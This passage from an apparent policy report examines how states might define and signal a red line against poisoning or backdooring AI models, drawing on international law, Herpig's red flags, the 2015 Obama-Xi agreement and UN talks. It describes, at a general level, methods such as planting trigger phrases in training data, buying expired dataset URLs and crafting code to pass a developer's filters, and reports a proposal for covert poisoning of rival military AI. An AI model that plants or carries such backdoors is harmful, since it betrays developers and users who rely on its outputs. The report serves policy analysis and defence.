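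The law is even less certain in wartime. Armies may not attack civilian objects, but most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought data is not an object, because it is intangible. If they are right, an army could corrupt a civilian logistics company's training data without breaking this rule, as long as the company's machines kept working. France disagrees and regards civilian data such as bank and medical records as protected. Whyte was writing mainly about competition short of war, but the dispute matters to anyone who plants a backdoor in peacetime to trigger it in a war.

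Lawyers treat sabotage through networks much as they treat espionage. According to Corn and Jensen, no rule makes either unlawful in itself, and legality depends on how a state carries out the operation and what effects it has. International law therefore doesn't provide a ready-made distinction for a strategist who wants to forbid poisoning while tolerating espionage.

Governments have also done little to develop it. Sander found that victims of cyber attacks often name the state they hold responsible without saying which law it has broken. After North Korea's destructive attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, Barack Obama called it "cyber vandalism", a term with no clear legal meaning. In 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of a "flagrant violation of international law" but did not say which rule it meant.

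### Seven red flags

In December 2025, Sven Herpig of Interface proposed seven "red flags", intended to be more practical for officials than legal doctrine. They describe operations that states should avoid and victims should answer firmly, even without agreement on whether the operations are legal. He prepared the list with a working group of 38 researchers and practitioners that paid particular attention to Chinese campaigns, so it probably reflects Western concerns better than Chinese ones.

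The flags are causing injury or death, inflicting widespread psychological harm, intervening in domestic politics, causing physical disruption, pre-positioning for civilian disruption, preparing a military battleground, and losing control of an operation. Some depend on harm that has already happened, while others concern preparation or carelessness.

A silently poisoned model would not raise most of these flags. It would not injure anyone or break any machinery, at least until somebody triggered it. It is also unlikely to count as causing widespread psychological harm, because Herpig generally excludes effects that stay hidden from the public. It might qualify as political intervention if the model helped to count votes. A chatbot that slightly favours one candidate is a much weaker case, since Herpig has in mind operations that directly alter, disrupt or discredit a political system.

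The flag for preparing a military battleground fits poisoning best. One of Herpig's examples is an intruder who alters the software updates for fighter jets so that their systems shut down when they cross a certain latitude. An AI model with a backdoor triggered by a marking on the ground would work the same way. Herpig treats break-ins at defence contractors and research institutes more leniently because they usually serve espionage, although an attacker would be most likely to reach a military model there before delivery. He makes an exception for tools with a clear destructive purpose, such as a built-in ability to wipe a whole network, but the purpose of a doctored training file is less obvious.

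The flag for civilian pre-positioning could cover a backdoor in a model that helps run a water system or power grid. Herpig defines this flag as intentionally placing malware or lasting access in such systems for future disruption, and a backdoor serves much the same purpose without needing a connection to the intruder. But an ordinary commercial chatbot would fall under neither flag, even if thousands of officials used it.

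Losing control is the flag most relevant to poisoning through the public web. Herpig's examples include malware that spreads by itself and contractors who act without proper supervision. Whoever posts poisoned text on the web cannot control which companies collect it, even though the text does not copy itself as a computer worm does. A Russian agency that posts text to plant a backdoor in American models may also plant it in Russian ones.

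Within days of the list's publication, Uren (2025), in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, doubted that the people who design cyber operations care about norms, and thought that a German think tank's preferred rules would not change what states do. Herpig had partly conceded this, writing that operators rarely try to meet norms in full but do weigh the political consequences and the risk of retaliation. He hoped to influence them by helping victims decide when to respond.

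Uren still expected most of the flags to have little effect. He thought states mostly refrain from pre-positioning and preparing the battlefield, but do both when they think they can get away with it. He cited Volt Typhoon, which Washington had strong reasons to oppose but had become a minor issue beside tariffs, critical minerals and AI exports. This makes any rule against poisoning harder to uphold, because a state can expect to get away with an operation that may never come to light. Uren was more hopeful about the flag for losing control, because governments do not want a careless contractor to start a crisis. If he is right, the best argument against seeding the web with backdoors may be that the attacker cannot control whom they affect.

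### What the intruder wanted

A rule based on intent would come closest to what people mean by the distinction between espionage and poisoning. A spy wants information, while a poisoner wants to change how the system behaves. The rule would therefore allow a spy to change a few files if the spying required it, but would prohibit a poisoner from planting a backdoor, even if nobody had used it. Chinese state media have made some language models more favourable to Beijing, apparently without anyone planning it, and the rule would not count such accidental effects as attacks.

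Intent is hard to prove because both spies and saboteurs want an AI company's data. Interface, whose flag on civilian pre-positioning relies on intent, recommends a firm response to such pre-positioning partly because the intruder's goal is so hard to establish. That may be prudent for a power grid, where misjudging the goal could leave a city without electricity. Applying the same approach to every AI developer would make most espionage against them grounds for retaliation.

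"Intent", however, can mean either that someone acted deliberately or that they had a particular purpose, and deliberate action is much easier to prove. An investigator who finds 250 new documents in a training set, all with the same rare phrase followed by gibberish, can be confident that somebody put them there deliberately. It is harder to establish whether that person wanted the backdoor for sabotage or espionage, or was testing whether the method worked. The Carnegie proposal requires proof only of deliberate action, since it forbids anyone to intentionally manipulate data, whatever their reason, while Corn and Jensen's test for coercion requires proof of purpose.

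### The criteria applied to five cases

The table applies each criterion by itself to the four borderline cases and to ordinary malware that a spy installs to copy files. "By act" means altering someone else's data or system without permission, "by target" means interfering with a system on a protected list, "by effect" means causing serious harm, and "by intent" means wanting an AI system to go wrong or to serve the attacker.

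| Case | By act | By target | By effect | By intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding the public web | Misses it | Depends on which models collect the text | Usually misses it | Catches it, if the purpose is clear |
| Spoiling one's own data to punish thieves | Rightly ignores it | Could catch it if a protected agency steals the data | Could catch it if the thief suffers serious harm | Catches it, although only a thief can suffer |
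| Activists corrupting their own pictures or web pages | Ignores it | Depends on which models collect them | Usually misses it | Catches it |
| A backdoor that nobody triggers | Catches it | Catches it if the model is on the list | Misses it | Catches it, if the planter meant to use it |
| A spy's malware | Wrongly catches it | Wrongly catches it in listed systems | Rightly ignores it | Rightly ignores it, if the victim can tell |

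The effect criterion fails for backdoors, the most important case. A government that waits for serious harm lets the attacker choose when to cause it. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a dormant backdoor may have no measurable effect.

Spoiled data shows why harm and intent can both mislead. Corn and Jensen repeat a Cold War story that the United States let the Soviet Union obtain doctored software that later caused a pipeline disaster. Other writers doubt that the disaster happened as described. If it did, the Americans intended and caused serious harm, and Corn and Jensen reasonably call this sabotage. A company that adds false data to its own database just to make a stolen copy useless is in a different position. A rule based only on the thief's losses could not distinguish the two cases.

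The activists are a special case because most cyber norms address states. Under the Carnegie wording, a government would be responsible only if it knowingly supported the activists and their actions counted as manipulating someone else's data.

The act criterion misses poisoning through the public web and wrongly covers spies' malware. The mistake over malware is easier to fix, because states can limit the rule to changes that affect what a system does for its owner. A hidden program that copies files to a foreign server usually does not affect this, but a doctored set of training examples does, or will once the developer uses it.

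### A defensible wording

A rule along these lines might read:

> A state should not secretly alter another country's AI model, or the data the model is trained on or retrieves, in a way that could change the model's answers or actions, and should not knowingly help others do so. This rule covers models that armed forces, governments or essential public services rely on. It applies as soon as the change is made, whether or not anyone exploits it. It does not cover changes that only let an intruder enter, stay hidden or copy information.

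This definition takes the prohibited act from the Carnegie proposal and adds a limit on targets, which gives governments a reason to care about the rule and keeps it from covering every model. It drops the test of what an intruder's tools can do, leaving only the test of what the intruder changed. It doesn't require proof of harm, and the only intent it requires is that the change was deliberate.

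The limit on targets is unclear because governments increasingly use commercial models, so any popular one could qualify for protection. Some of the most sensitive uses are also secret, so an adversary would have to guess which models were off limits or treat all the leading ones as protected. That broader protection might suit a government that wants the rule, but other states may not agree to a ban whose scope they cannot check.

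Intelligence agencies would also object that the wording forbids some spying as well as poisoning. It would ban a backdoor that makes a coding agent send its user's files abroad, even though the purpose is espionage, because the attacker has changed what the agent does. There is a good argument for banning this, since an attacker who can run any program through a backdoor can copy files one day and delete them the next, and the victim cannot tell which the attacker intends. But a state that valued such access might refuse to accept the rule.

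The wording is also too complicated for states to arrive at through tacit bargaining alone. By Schelling's reasoning, "no altering" is simple enough, but an adversary could not work out the exceptions for spies or the limit on targets from a few rounds of retaliation, so someone would have to state them.

The rule's largest gap is text published on the public web. A state that publishes false articles on its own sites has not altered anybody's data, even if it hopes foreign models will learn from the articles. Extending the rule to all such text would make ordinary propaganda a violation, so few governments would sign it. A narrower extension might work for documents that contain a hidden trigger, since these have no use as propaganda and no innocent reader needs them. It would not cover text that repeats a political claim thousands of times.

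Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a corrupted coding model shows how an attacker could plant a backdoor without breaking the rule. The Chinese operatives copy the company's data filters, then publish code that will pass them. Neither step alters anything that belongs to the victim. The extension to hidden triggers would catch the published code only if someone recognised the trigger, and the operatives designed the code to prevent that. Otherwise a government would have to connect the two steps and show that the operatives copied the filters to get the code past them, which means proving intent after all.

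## How a red line is declared: by statement or by conduct

A government that had settled on a rule against poisoning would still have to communicate it to its rivals. Whyte says it can either declare the rule or demonstrate it by responding to some operations and letting others pass. Declarations about other cyber operations have had mixed results. Poisoning is especially hard to discourage by demonstration, because a victim can't respond to an operation it never noticed.

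### What a declaration has to contain

In this report, a state sets a red line when it says, or shows by its conduct, that it will respond if a certain limit is crossed. *Cyber Red Lines*, by Tennant, Nolan and House, defines the term much more narrowly, as the point at which an act is so grave that international law would generally accept force in response. Very little poisoning would reach that point. The broader definition also covers limits that states enforce with sanctions, criminal charges or operations of their own.

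A complete declaration names an act, a target and a consequence. A government might say it will disable the servers used by anyone who alters the training data of its missile-warning models. American statements have rarely been this complete. Fischerkeller collected several made between 2011 and 2015. In 2011 the White House reserved the right to answer "hostile acts" with all necessary means, which left the act and the consequence open. A year later Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, described the harm more clearly, as an attack that would kill Americans or cause significant physical destruction, but he said only that the country needed the option to act against it.

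The sanctions programme that Barack Obama created in April 2015 at least had a definite consequence. In December 2016 he extended it to people who interfere with elections by "tampering with, altering, or causing misappropriation of data". This is among the closest things to a declared American line against corrupting data, but the same clause also covers taking data, so it singles out election interference without distinguishing espionage from poisoning.

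The government must also choose whether to declare its red line publicly or privately. If it does so publicly, allies and companies know what to expect and can see whether it keeps its word. A private declaration lets the rival comply without appearing to give in. Neither creates a norm by itself. The political scientist Martha Finnemore, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2017, argued that American complaints about commercial spying did not create a norm, and that one began to form only when China and other G20 countries signed up.

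### What conduct can teach

Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point explains how two sides might settle on a limit without discussing it. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had arranged nothing and could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon was better than 11.40 only because each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling thought rivals could find limits in war in much the same way.

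Such a limit may be unfair. Schelling argued that when two sides can't talk freely, they may have to accept whatever solution stands out, even if it hurts one of them more. Fischerkeller's example is a ban on botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely. The ban would be simple and inconvenience everyone, but it would probably hurt Russia the most. A ban on altering AI models might likewise hurt whichever state was best at altering them the most.

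Fischerkeller and Harknett expect states to find limits on their activity in computer networks by showing restraint where their interests overlap and competing where those interests conflict. They think some of these understandings may later become formal agreements. They favour explicit negotiation for operations equivalent to armed conflict, and tacit bargaining for everything below that level.

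In practice, statement and conduct overlap. Schelling counted public statements as part of tacit bargaining, as long as they were not direct messages to the enemy. Jun (2022) argued that tacit interaction would not be enough to produce common rules, and that the United States also needed active diplomacy and explicit bargaining. States may also not be trying to communicate at all. An article in War on the Rocks argues that their behaviour in networks looks more like the fait accompli, in which a state takes what it wants and leaves the other side to adjust. The victim of such an operation may therefore see a message where none was intended.

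Even a deliberate message can fail. Whyte notes that American operations meant to impose costs will not do so if the adversary can rebuild its servers cheaply, and that outsiders know little about authoritarian governments' budgets. The Americans may think they have punished an operation severely when the adversary has barely noticed.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The best-documented declared line dates from September 2015, when Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), the United States had for years accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of stealing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of intellectual property and business data. In May 2014, the United States charged five members of the Chinese military with economic espionage. The deal shocked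 many observers because Beijing had never formally acknowledged conducting cyber operations, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*.

Talks followed on how to request help with cybercrime and how to use a new hotline, and Britain reached a similar agreement with China, according to CFR's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*. In November the G20 adopted almost the same wording. Lindsay (2016) called this the first time governments had expressed a consensus for restricting a form of espionage. He also noted that the text left a large grey area because it did not cover spying on companies to help a country's defence industry or trade negotiators.

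The main figures on what happened next come from the security company FireEye. It followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests, and identified 262 break-ins between early 2013 and June 2016, in the United States and 25 other countries. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives three of the monthly counts:

| Month | Break-ins FireEye counted |
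|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| July 2015 | 40 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

So the count had fallen by over 40% before the two presidents met, and the agreement can't explain that part of the decline. The count fell faster after July 2015, which is consistent with the agreement having some effect. But the report was published in June 2016, and victims often take months to discover an intruder, so its figure for May 2016 was probably too low.

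The figures also don't measure violations of the agreement, which banned theft for a particular purpose. FireEye counted break-ins of all kinds, including some at government offices. CIO's *FireEye*, a news report on the same data, adds that 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan after the agreement. Whether those break-ins violated the agreement depends on who received any stolen data.

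Observers also disagree about why the break-ins declined. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists several influences, including Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American charges and sanctions. In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, emphasised the 2014 charges. An analysis in Lawfare attributes the decline more to cooperation than to coercion, arguing that American exposure of the hackers helped Xi centralise the armed forces and stop soldiers from hacking for private profit.

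Lindsay expected the agreement to reduce amateurish spying and encourage better tradecraft. The military's hackers had been careless and easy to catch, while the more skilful Ministry of State Security kept spying on economic targets after the summit. If he was right, FireEye's figures fell partly because the remaining spies were harder to detect.

By 2018 people were drawing opposite conclusions from a US National Counterintelligence and Security Center report on economic espionage. Fischerkeller cited it as evidence that the agreement had failed. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) took it to imply that the agreement might have had its intended effect. CNAS (2018), an American think tank, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the terms, partly because the terms were so ambiguous. According to *From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen,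 Sweijs and colleagues, 2020), China's incentive to comply also weakened as relations soured and the two countries began a tariff war.

The agreement probably contributed to a real change in Chinese hacking, at least for a while, but alongside criminal charges, a threat of sanctions and reforms that Xi wanted anyway. The case modestly supports declaring a line against poisoning. It also suggests that a state may respond by hiding its operations better, which would be easier with poisoning than with theft.

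### Two warnings to Russia

Before the 2016 presidential election, the Obama administration told Russia that tampering with polling or voter registration systems would cross a red line. Smeets notes that the administration sent the warning over the hotline between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The warning specified an act and a target, and the channel made clear how seriously Washington took such tampering.

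The Senate intelligence committee later found no evidence that anyone had changed votes or altered registration records. Russian hackers had entered the Illinois voter database that summer, before the hotline message. They could have changed or deleted records but apparently only copied them. After the message, WikiLeaks kept publishing emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. After the election, Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions.

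This outcome fits equally well with the warning having worked and with Russia never having intended to alter the records, and a single election can't settle which is true. The case does show that a line against altering data can leave out the most damaging part of an operation. Stealing and publishing the emails affected the campaign without changing anything in a voting system.

The second warning concerned targets. In Geneva in June 2021, Joe Biden told Vladimir Putin that 16 kinds of critical infrastructure should be off limits to attack, and gave him a list of them. These were the sectors that the US government already used for domestic policy, including energy, dams, communications and the defence industry. Biden also reminded Putin that the United States had significant cyber capabilities. A month earlier, criminals whom American officials believed to be in Russia had attacked Colonial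 Pipeline with ransomware, leading the company to shut down a major fuel pipeline.

In July the Russian-speaking gang REvil attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, hundreds of other businesses. In September the gang BlackMatter, which claimed to spare critical infrastructure, attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. When the cooperative objected that it was part of the food supply, BlackMatter replied that the cooperative didn't qualify. A senior FBI official said that month that he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown. Russia arrested several alleged members of REvil in January 2022, but it invaded Ukraine a few weeks later and cooperation largely ended.

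The list's effect is hard to measure because the attacks that prompted it came mainly from criminals, and Moscow's control over them was uncertain. The list is also a poor model for a rule on poisoning. It covered much of the American economy, including the information technology sector, to which most AI developers presumably belong. But Biden spoke only of "attack", and neither copying a developer's data nor poisoning it by changing a few examples is clearly an attack.

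### An ambiguous message in Geneva

China reportedly made a much vaguer declaration in December 2024, when its officials met members of the outgoing Biden administration, also in Geneva. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story the following April. According to *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025), Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese foreign ministry, indicated that the break-ins at American infrastructure resulted from US military support for Taiwan. The Americans were startled. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* notes that they were used to hearing Chinese officials blame a criminal group.

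A former US official told the *Journal* that the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The Chinese foreign ministry publicly rejected the report.

If the delegation understood correctly, China was drawing a red line around Taiwan and using Volt Typhoon to suggest what might happen if the United States crossed it. Ambiguity let Beijing make the threat and still deny the hacking, but it also meant that the message depended on how a few listeners interpreted it, and not all of them agreed. The episode is also some evidence against relying on conduct alone to declare a red line. American agencies had already concluded from Volt Typhoon's behaviour that it was preparing for disruption, but only a conversation connected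 the break-ins so directly to American policy on Taiwan.

### Reasons to stay silent

Critics of red lines worry that a stated limit will seem to permit everything below it. The Obama administration gave this as a reason for keeping its thresholds vague, and the leaked emails of 2016 show what a narrow warning can fail to cover. But silence can also look like permission. Paul Nakasone told senators in 2018 that the longer the United States did nothing, the longer its adversaries could set their own norms. Finnemore makes a similar point about habit and thinks the 2014 charges against Chinese officers were partly meant to keep commercial theft from seeming normal.

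The danger that rivals will act just below a limit is greatest when the limit is a matter of degree, such as a ban on "significant" disruption. A ban on any alteration of a model leaves no such room, although rivals could still use methods it does not cover, such as publishing misleading text on their own websites. A government can also say that its list of forbidden acts is incomplete, though this makes the limits less clear.

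Another objection concerns credibility. If a state ignores a breach, others may doubt its next warning, and if it responds only to protect its reputation, it may end up in a confrontation it didn't want. Tennant and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a public prohibition can provoke the behaviour it forbids. These are good reasons to avoid dramatic threats, but they don't rule out declaring a line with a modest penalty that the government is willing to impose every time. A private warning is also easier to drop, because fewer people know about it. Making threats sparingly should help too, given Smeets's complaint that the United States already has too many red lines.

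The last objection is that, to show who broke a rule, a government may have to reveal that it has access to the culprit's network, and then lose that access. Faesen and colleagues found that detailed public accusations over Russia's election hacking raised the burden of proof for such accusations. One reply is that private companies can often publish their own evidence. In 2013 the security company Mandiant linked a long series of thefts to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. A government can also impose sanctions without publishing everything it knows, though it then has to ask others to trust it.

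### Why silence teaches the wrong lesson about poisoning

Schelling wanted a limit whose breach would be "an overt and dramatic act", whereas a poisoner tries to hide the breach. When Schelling described the rules that American bombers followed on patrol, he assumed that the Soviet Union could at least partly monitor whether the bombers stayed on their side of the line.

A poisoner can learn from a response only if the victim notices the poisoning, works out who did it and responds visibly, and the poisoner connects the response to the right operation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government notices 30% of the poisoning operations against it, identifies the culprit in half of those, and responds to 80% of the ones it can attribute. It would respond to only 12% of all the operations. If the odds were the same each time, a poisoner who carried out five operations would have about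 a 53% chance of seeing no response, which is also what the poisoner would see if the government didn't object to being poisoned.

Spies also work in secret, but defenders catch them often enough that both sides have learned roughly what to expect. States have no such experience with poisoning by break-in, because none has publicly caught another doing it. The first response might also come long after the act, because a backdoor can stay hidden for months. If the victim then imposed sanctions, the poisoner might reasonably think they were a response to a more recent dispute.

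A response can also teach the poisoner to hide better. Lindsay thought the real lesson of the 2015 agreement was to avoid getting caught. A state sanctioned over one backdoor learns which of its methods the victim can detect, and can switch to another. The victim may therefore prefer to remove the backdoor quietly, which keeps its detection methods secret but leaves the other side thinking the operation went unnoticed.

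Declaration avoids part of this problem because a government can announce a rule before anyone has broken it, and needs proof only to enforce it. Honest states learn from the announcement what to avoid, and cautious ones may comply rather than risk discovery. The announcement does much less to stop a state that is confident of staying hidden.

### Warning, publishing and accusing together

Private warnings reduce the need for proof, because a government that planted a backdoor already knows it did so. If the victim sent the culprit the trigger phrase, the culprit would know that the operation had failed and that the victim objected. The victim would not have to reveal how it had identified the culprit, although it would reveal that it could find that kind of backdoor. If the victim accused the wrong country, however, that government might think the victim had invented the backdoor as a pretext.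 Other states also would not learn from a private warning where the victim draws the line.

Published evidence reaches everyone, and a backdoor can be unusually easy to demonstrate because anyone with access to the model can enter the trigger and see what happens. But publishing the trigger would also show criminals how to use the backdoor in every copy still in use. The developer of a commercial model could withdraw the old version first, but some copies of an open model would stay in use indefinitely. The demonstration would also prove only that the backdoor existed. To show who put it there, the government would still need evidence from the break-in or from its own spies.

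A joint accusation can partly make up for the evidence a government keeps secret, since allies may have seen the same attackers in their own networks. It also makes the breach harder to dismiss as a quarrel between two rivals. Faesen and colleagues think breaches of the agreement on commercial theft were dismissed this way when the United States and China fell out over trade. They found that public accusations and criminal charges generally carried less risk of setting a harmful precedent than more coercive measures, such as planting malware in the other side's infrastructure.

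If several allies use the same commercial model, each can test its own copy for poisoning without seeing the others' intelligence, which makes one part of a joint accusation easier. They could agree within days that the model had a backdoor but still disagree for months about who planted it.

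## Whether states are likely to adopt a tighter definition

Whyte's fourth step depended on low-level operations becoming a greater threat to core capabilities than they were in 2020. No state has publicly caught another breaking in to poison its AI, so governments may not yet have felt that threat, and the lack of a tighter definition in December 2026 doesn't refute him. Their statements since 2020 give some idea of whether they will adopt one. They often describe poisoning as a danger to defend against, but almost never as something they must not do themselves.

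### What governments have said since 2020

In 2021, a UN group of experts from 25 countries and a UN working group open to every member state each published a report, and neither report mentioned training data. The experts did expand on the 2015 norm about supply chains, suggesting that governments consider measures to prohibit harmful hidden functions in digital products. This suggestion could cover a backdoor in an AI model, but like the norm itself, it is mostly about prevention and doesn't stop a government from planting backdoors abroad.

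A second working group, which finished its work in July 2025, agreed by consensus that AI systems must be secure and that the data used to train them also needs attention, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*. This is the closest the UN's cyber talks have come to naming poisoning, and they treated it only as a danger. The European Union and several developing countries had wanted to give AI threats priority, but the United States and Israel opposed going into detail because they considered the subject outside the mandates of the group and its successor.

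The successor, a permanent body called the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* predicts that the body will spend its first years applying the existing norms instead of writing new ones. Any member can block a decision. AI will probably come up anyway, partly because the chair also co-chairs separate UN talks on AI governance. The body's two thematic groups, where states are supposed to discuss practical problems with experts, are due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026. Many of those experts won't be there because member states vetoed 50 of the first 92 organisations that applied to take part.

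Specialists disagree about whether the 2015 norms need to change. James Lewis (2026), in RUSI's *UN Norms*, points out that they don't address AI and thinks states should update them. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that the existing norms can already cover AI, as long as they focus on behaviour and intent. If that is right, states could tighten the definition somewhat more easily, because they could agree on how to read an old norm without negotiating a new one.

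National legal positions add little evidence that states will adopt a tighter definition. By October 2026, only 37 states had published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, compares what such positions say about war. Twenty-four mention what counts as an "attack". Half take a broad view that doesn't require physical damage, six take a narrow one, and six leave the matter open. Only 11 states address whether data is an "object" that the laws of war can protect. Seven say it is, Israel and Denmark say it isn't, and two are undecided. Pakistan comes closest to describing poisoning, because its idea of an attack includes attempts to manipulate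 the data that critical infrastructure needs to run smoothly.

Even the broadest of these positions would not ban poisoning. If an operation counts as an attack, it falls under the rules on what an army may attack, which allow military targets. A state that treats data as an object protects hospital records, but it also accepts that data which helps the enemy fight can be a legitimate target. NATO's training data, in Whyte's example, would probably qualify. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also concentrated on civilians, urging states at the Global Mechanism's July session to give particular attention to civilian data in armed conflict, as CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* reports.

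Security agencies have been much more direct about the danger. In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain and the United States, named data poisoning in their guidelines for building secure AI. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI data security. They warned, among other things, that a published dataset is often just a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired address and put altered content there, which the next developer to download the dataset will collect. The agencies advised developers to record where their data comes from and to sign the data digitally, so that later changes show up.

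China's Ministry of State Security issued its own public warning in August 2025 that a model's harmful output could rise by 11.2% if 0.01% of its training text was false, and called for tighter control over data sources. Neither this warning nor the allied guidance includes a promise not to poison foreign models. Defensive advice rarely contains one, so the omission is weak evidence of bad intentions. But the NSA and the Ministry of State Security are also among the organisations best placed to carry out the attacks they describe.

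Talks on military AI are at an earlier stage. UN members held their first informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva in June 2026, and GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the great powers' reluctance to make norms together as an obstacle to anything more permanent. In September, UNIDIR published Lopez Conte (2026), *From Cyberspace to AI*, a study of what these talks could learn from two decades of cyber diplomacy, covering areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence building. For poisoning, the supply-chain norm looks easiest to carry over, because a military model also passes through contractors, data suppliers and updates before use. Accountability looks hardest, because states have seldom held one another to existing cyber norms, even for operations that everyone could see.

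### Reasons to draw a line

Armed forces have more to lose from poisoning than they did when Whyte was writing. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US military uses its Maven system for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support their own commanders. Bresnick and Probasco think armies may respond by corrupting the data that a rival's systems analyse. This reliance on AI also gives more governments a reason to want a rule against poisoning, since the rule would protect systems their own commanders use.

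The common interest is strongest where a rival's mistake would endanger the attacker too. An attacker who poisons a missile-warning model so that it misses real missiles can't be sure it won't also report imaginary ones. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with radars and satellites. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which mainly meant spy satellites.

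The 1972 promise is a closer precedent for Whyte's distinction than most of what cyber diplomacy has produced, because it accepted spying but forbade tampering. Both sides had a strong reason to keep it, since each needed its satellites to check that the other was obeying the treaty. Commercial AI gives states no such mutual reason for restraint, but nuclear command might. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which shows that the two governments can still agree on something narrow about AI. A promise not to tamper with the models that inform that decision would be a logical next step, though a much harder one.

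Shared dependence on AI is a weaker argument. Poisoned public text or open models can affect the poisoner's own country, but a careful attacker can mostly avoid this. They can corrupt a private dataset or choose a trigger that only the victim's system will encounter, such as the company-specific file path that Hu and colleagues tested. Shared dependence therefore gives states a good reason to forbid indiscriminate poisoning of public data, but little reason to forbid targeted poisoning.

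Corrupting data could also harm civilians. Bresnick and Probasco warn that its use as a military strategy could profoundly affect how civilians use data. Armies and civilians often rely on the same satellite images, maps and shipping records, so anyone who corrupts these to mislead a general may also mislead a relief agency. Similarly, when armies jam satellite navigation to confuse drones and missiles, airline pilots lose their navigation signals. States would probably agree more easily to a rule protecting only the data that armies and civilians share than to one covering military models, because they would have to give up less.

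### The case for keeping poisoning available

Some strategists want their own side to use poisoning. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, recommends that the United States covertly corrupt the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia. Mislabelled training images might, for example, lead an enemy drone to misidentify American vehicles. Conti wants these operations to begin in peacetime, before the rival's systems reach a battlefield. Corn and Jensen had examined only whether such operations could be lawful.

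He thinks the surest and riskiest method is to recruit an engineer who works on the rival's system. Other methods are to plant a backdoor or introduce small distortions that build up over time. The president would have to approve these operations formally and notify Congress, as American law requires for covert action. Planners would borrow principles from the laws of war, although those laws don't bind them in peacetime. They would poison only military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

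Conti acknowledges that rivals could do the same to the United States, which is particularly exposed because its armed forces and their suppliers use open, commercial and foreign data. He also warns that an enemy might keep using a corrupted weapon, kill civilians with it and blame Washington, and that poisoning could weaken trust in AI around the world. He accepts these risks because he puts national security and the safety of American troops first.

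He doesn't address a conflict between two of his aims. He wants enemy systems to make mistakes, which works best while the enemy trusts them. He also wants the enemy to lose confidence in its AI and go back to slower human decisions, which requires it to suspect that something is wrong. One operation could achieve the first and then the second, but planners can't count on having both at once. Limiting a trigger to military situations also gives less protection than it seems to, since the misidentified object could be a school bus.

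Even so, the incentive he describes is real. Poisoning takes few resources compared with the defences it forces on the other side, and a state that gave it up would gain little unless it could tell that its rivals had done the same.

### Why agreement is hard

Nobody has a good way to check whether states are complying with a tighter definition. Lewis considers third-party inspection of computer networks technically difficult and politically unacceptable, and AI would make both problems worse. Inspectors looking for a backdoor would need the training data and weights of military models, which a spy would want to steal. Even with full access, they could miss a well-hidden backdoor.

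Lewis suggests the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement under which countries limit their exports of missile technology, as a precedent for accountability without inspectors. Its members check on one another through shared intelligence, and he thinks they have seldom broken the rules because they agree about the danger. The United States and its allies could run a similar arrangement for poisoning, but it would do little to restrain China and Russia, the countries they are most worried about.

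Distrust makes even modest talks difficult. According to Lewis, the leading adversaries in cyberspace have had no regular security dialogue for over a decade, and nothing has frightened them into one as the Cuban missile crisis did Washington and Moscow. The 2026 quarrel over distillation has added to the distrust. If the United States and China can't agree on what to call copying through a customer account, they will struggle to define something as well hidden as a backdoor. Armed forces don't even have a settled vocabulary for military AI. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common one across services, agencies and countries.

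Vagueness is also useful to governments. Lewis expects the major powers to keep refusing to define the use of force in networks, because they regard it as a political decision and want to make it themselves. Without a definition of poisoning, a victim can decide case by case whether to respond, and a culprit can deny having broken any rule. The lack of a definition could be harmful in a crisis, when a government most needs to know what an intrusion means. But a crisis may never come, and officials would lose flexibility as soon as they agreed to a definition.

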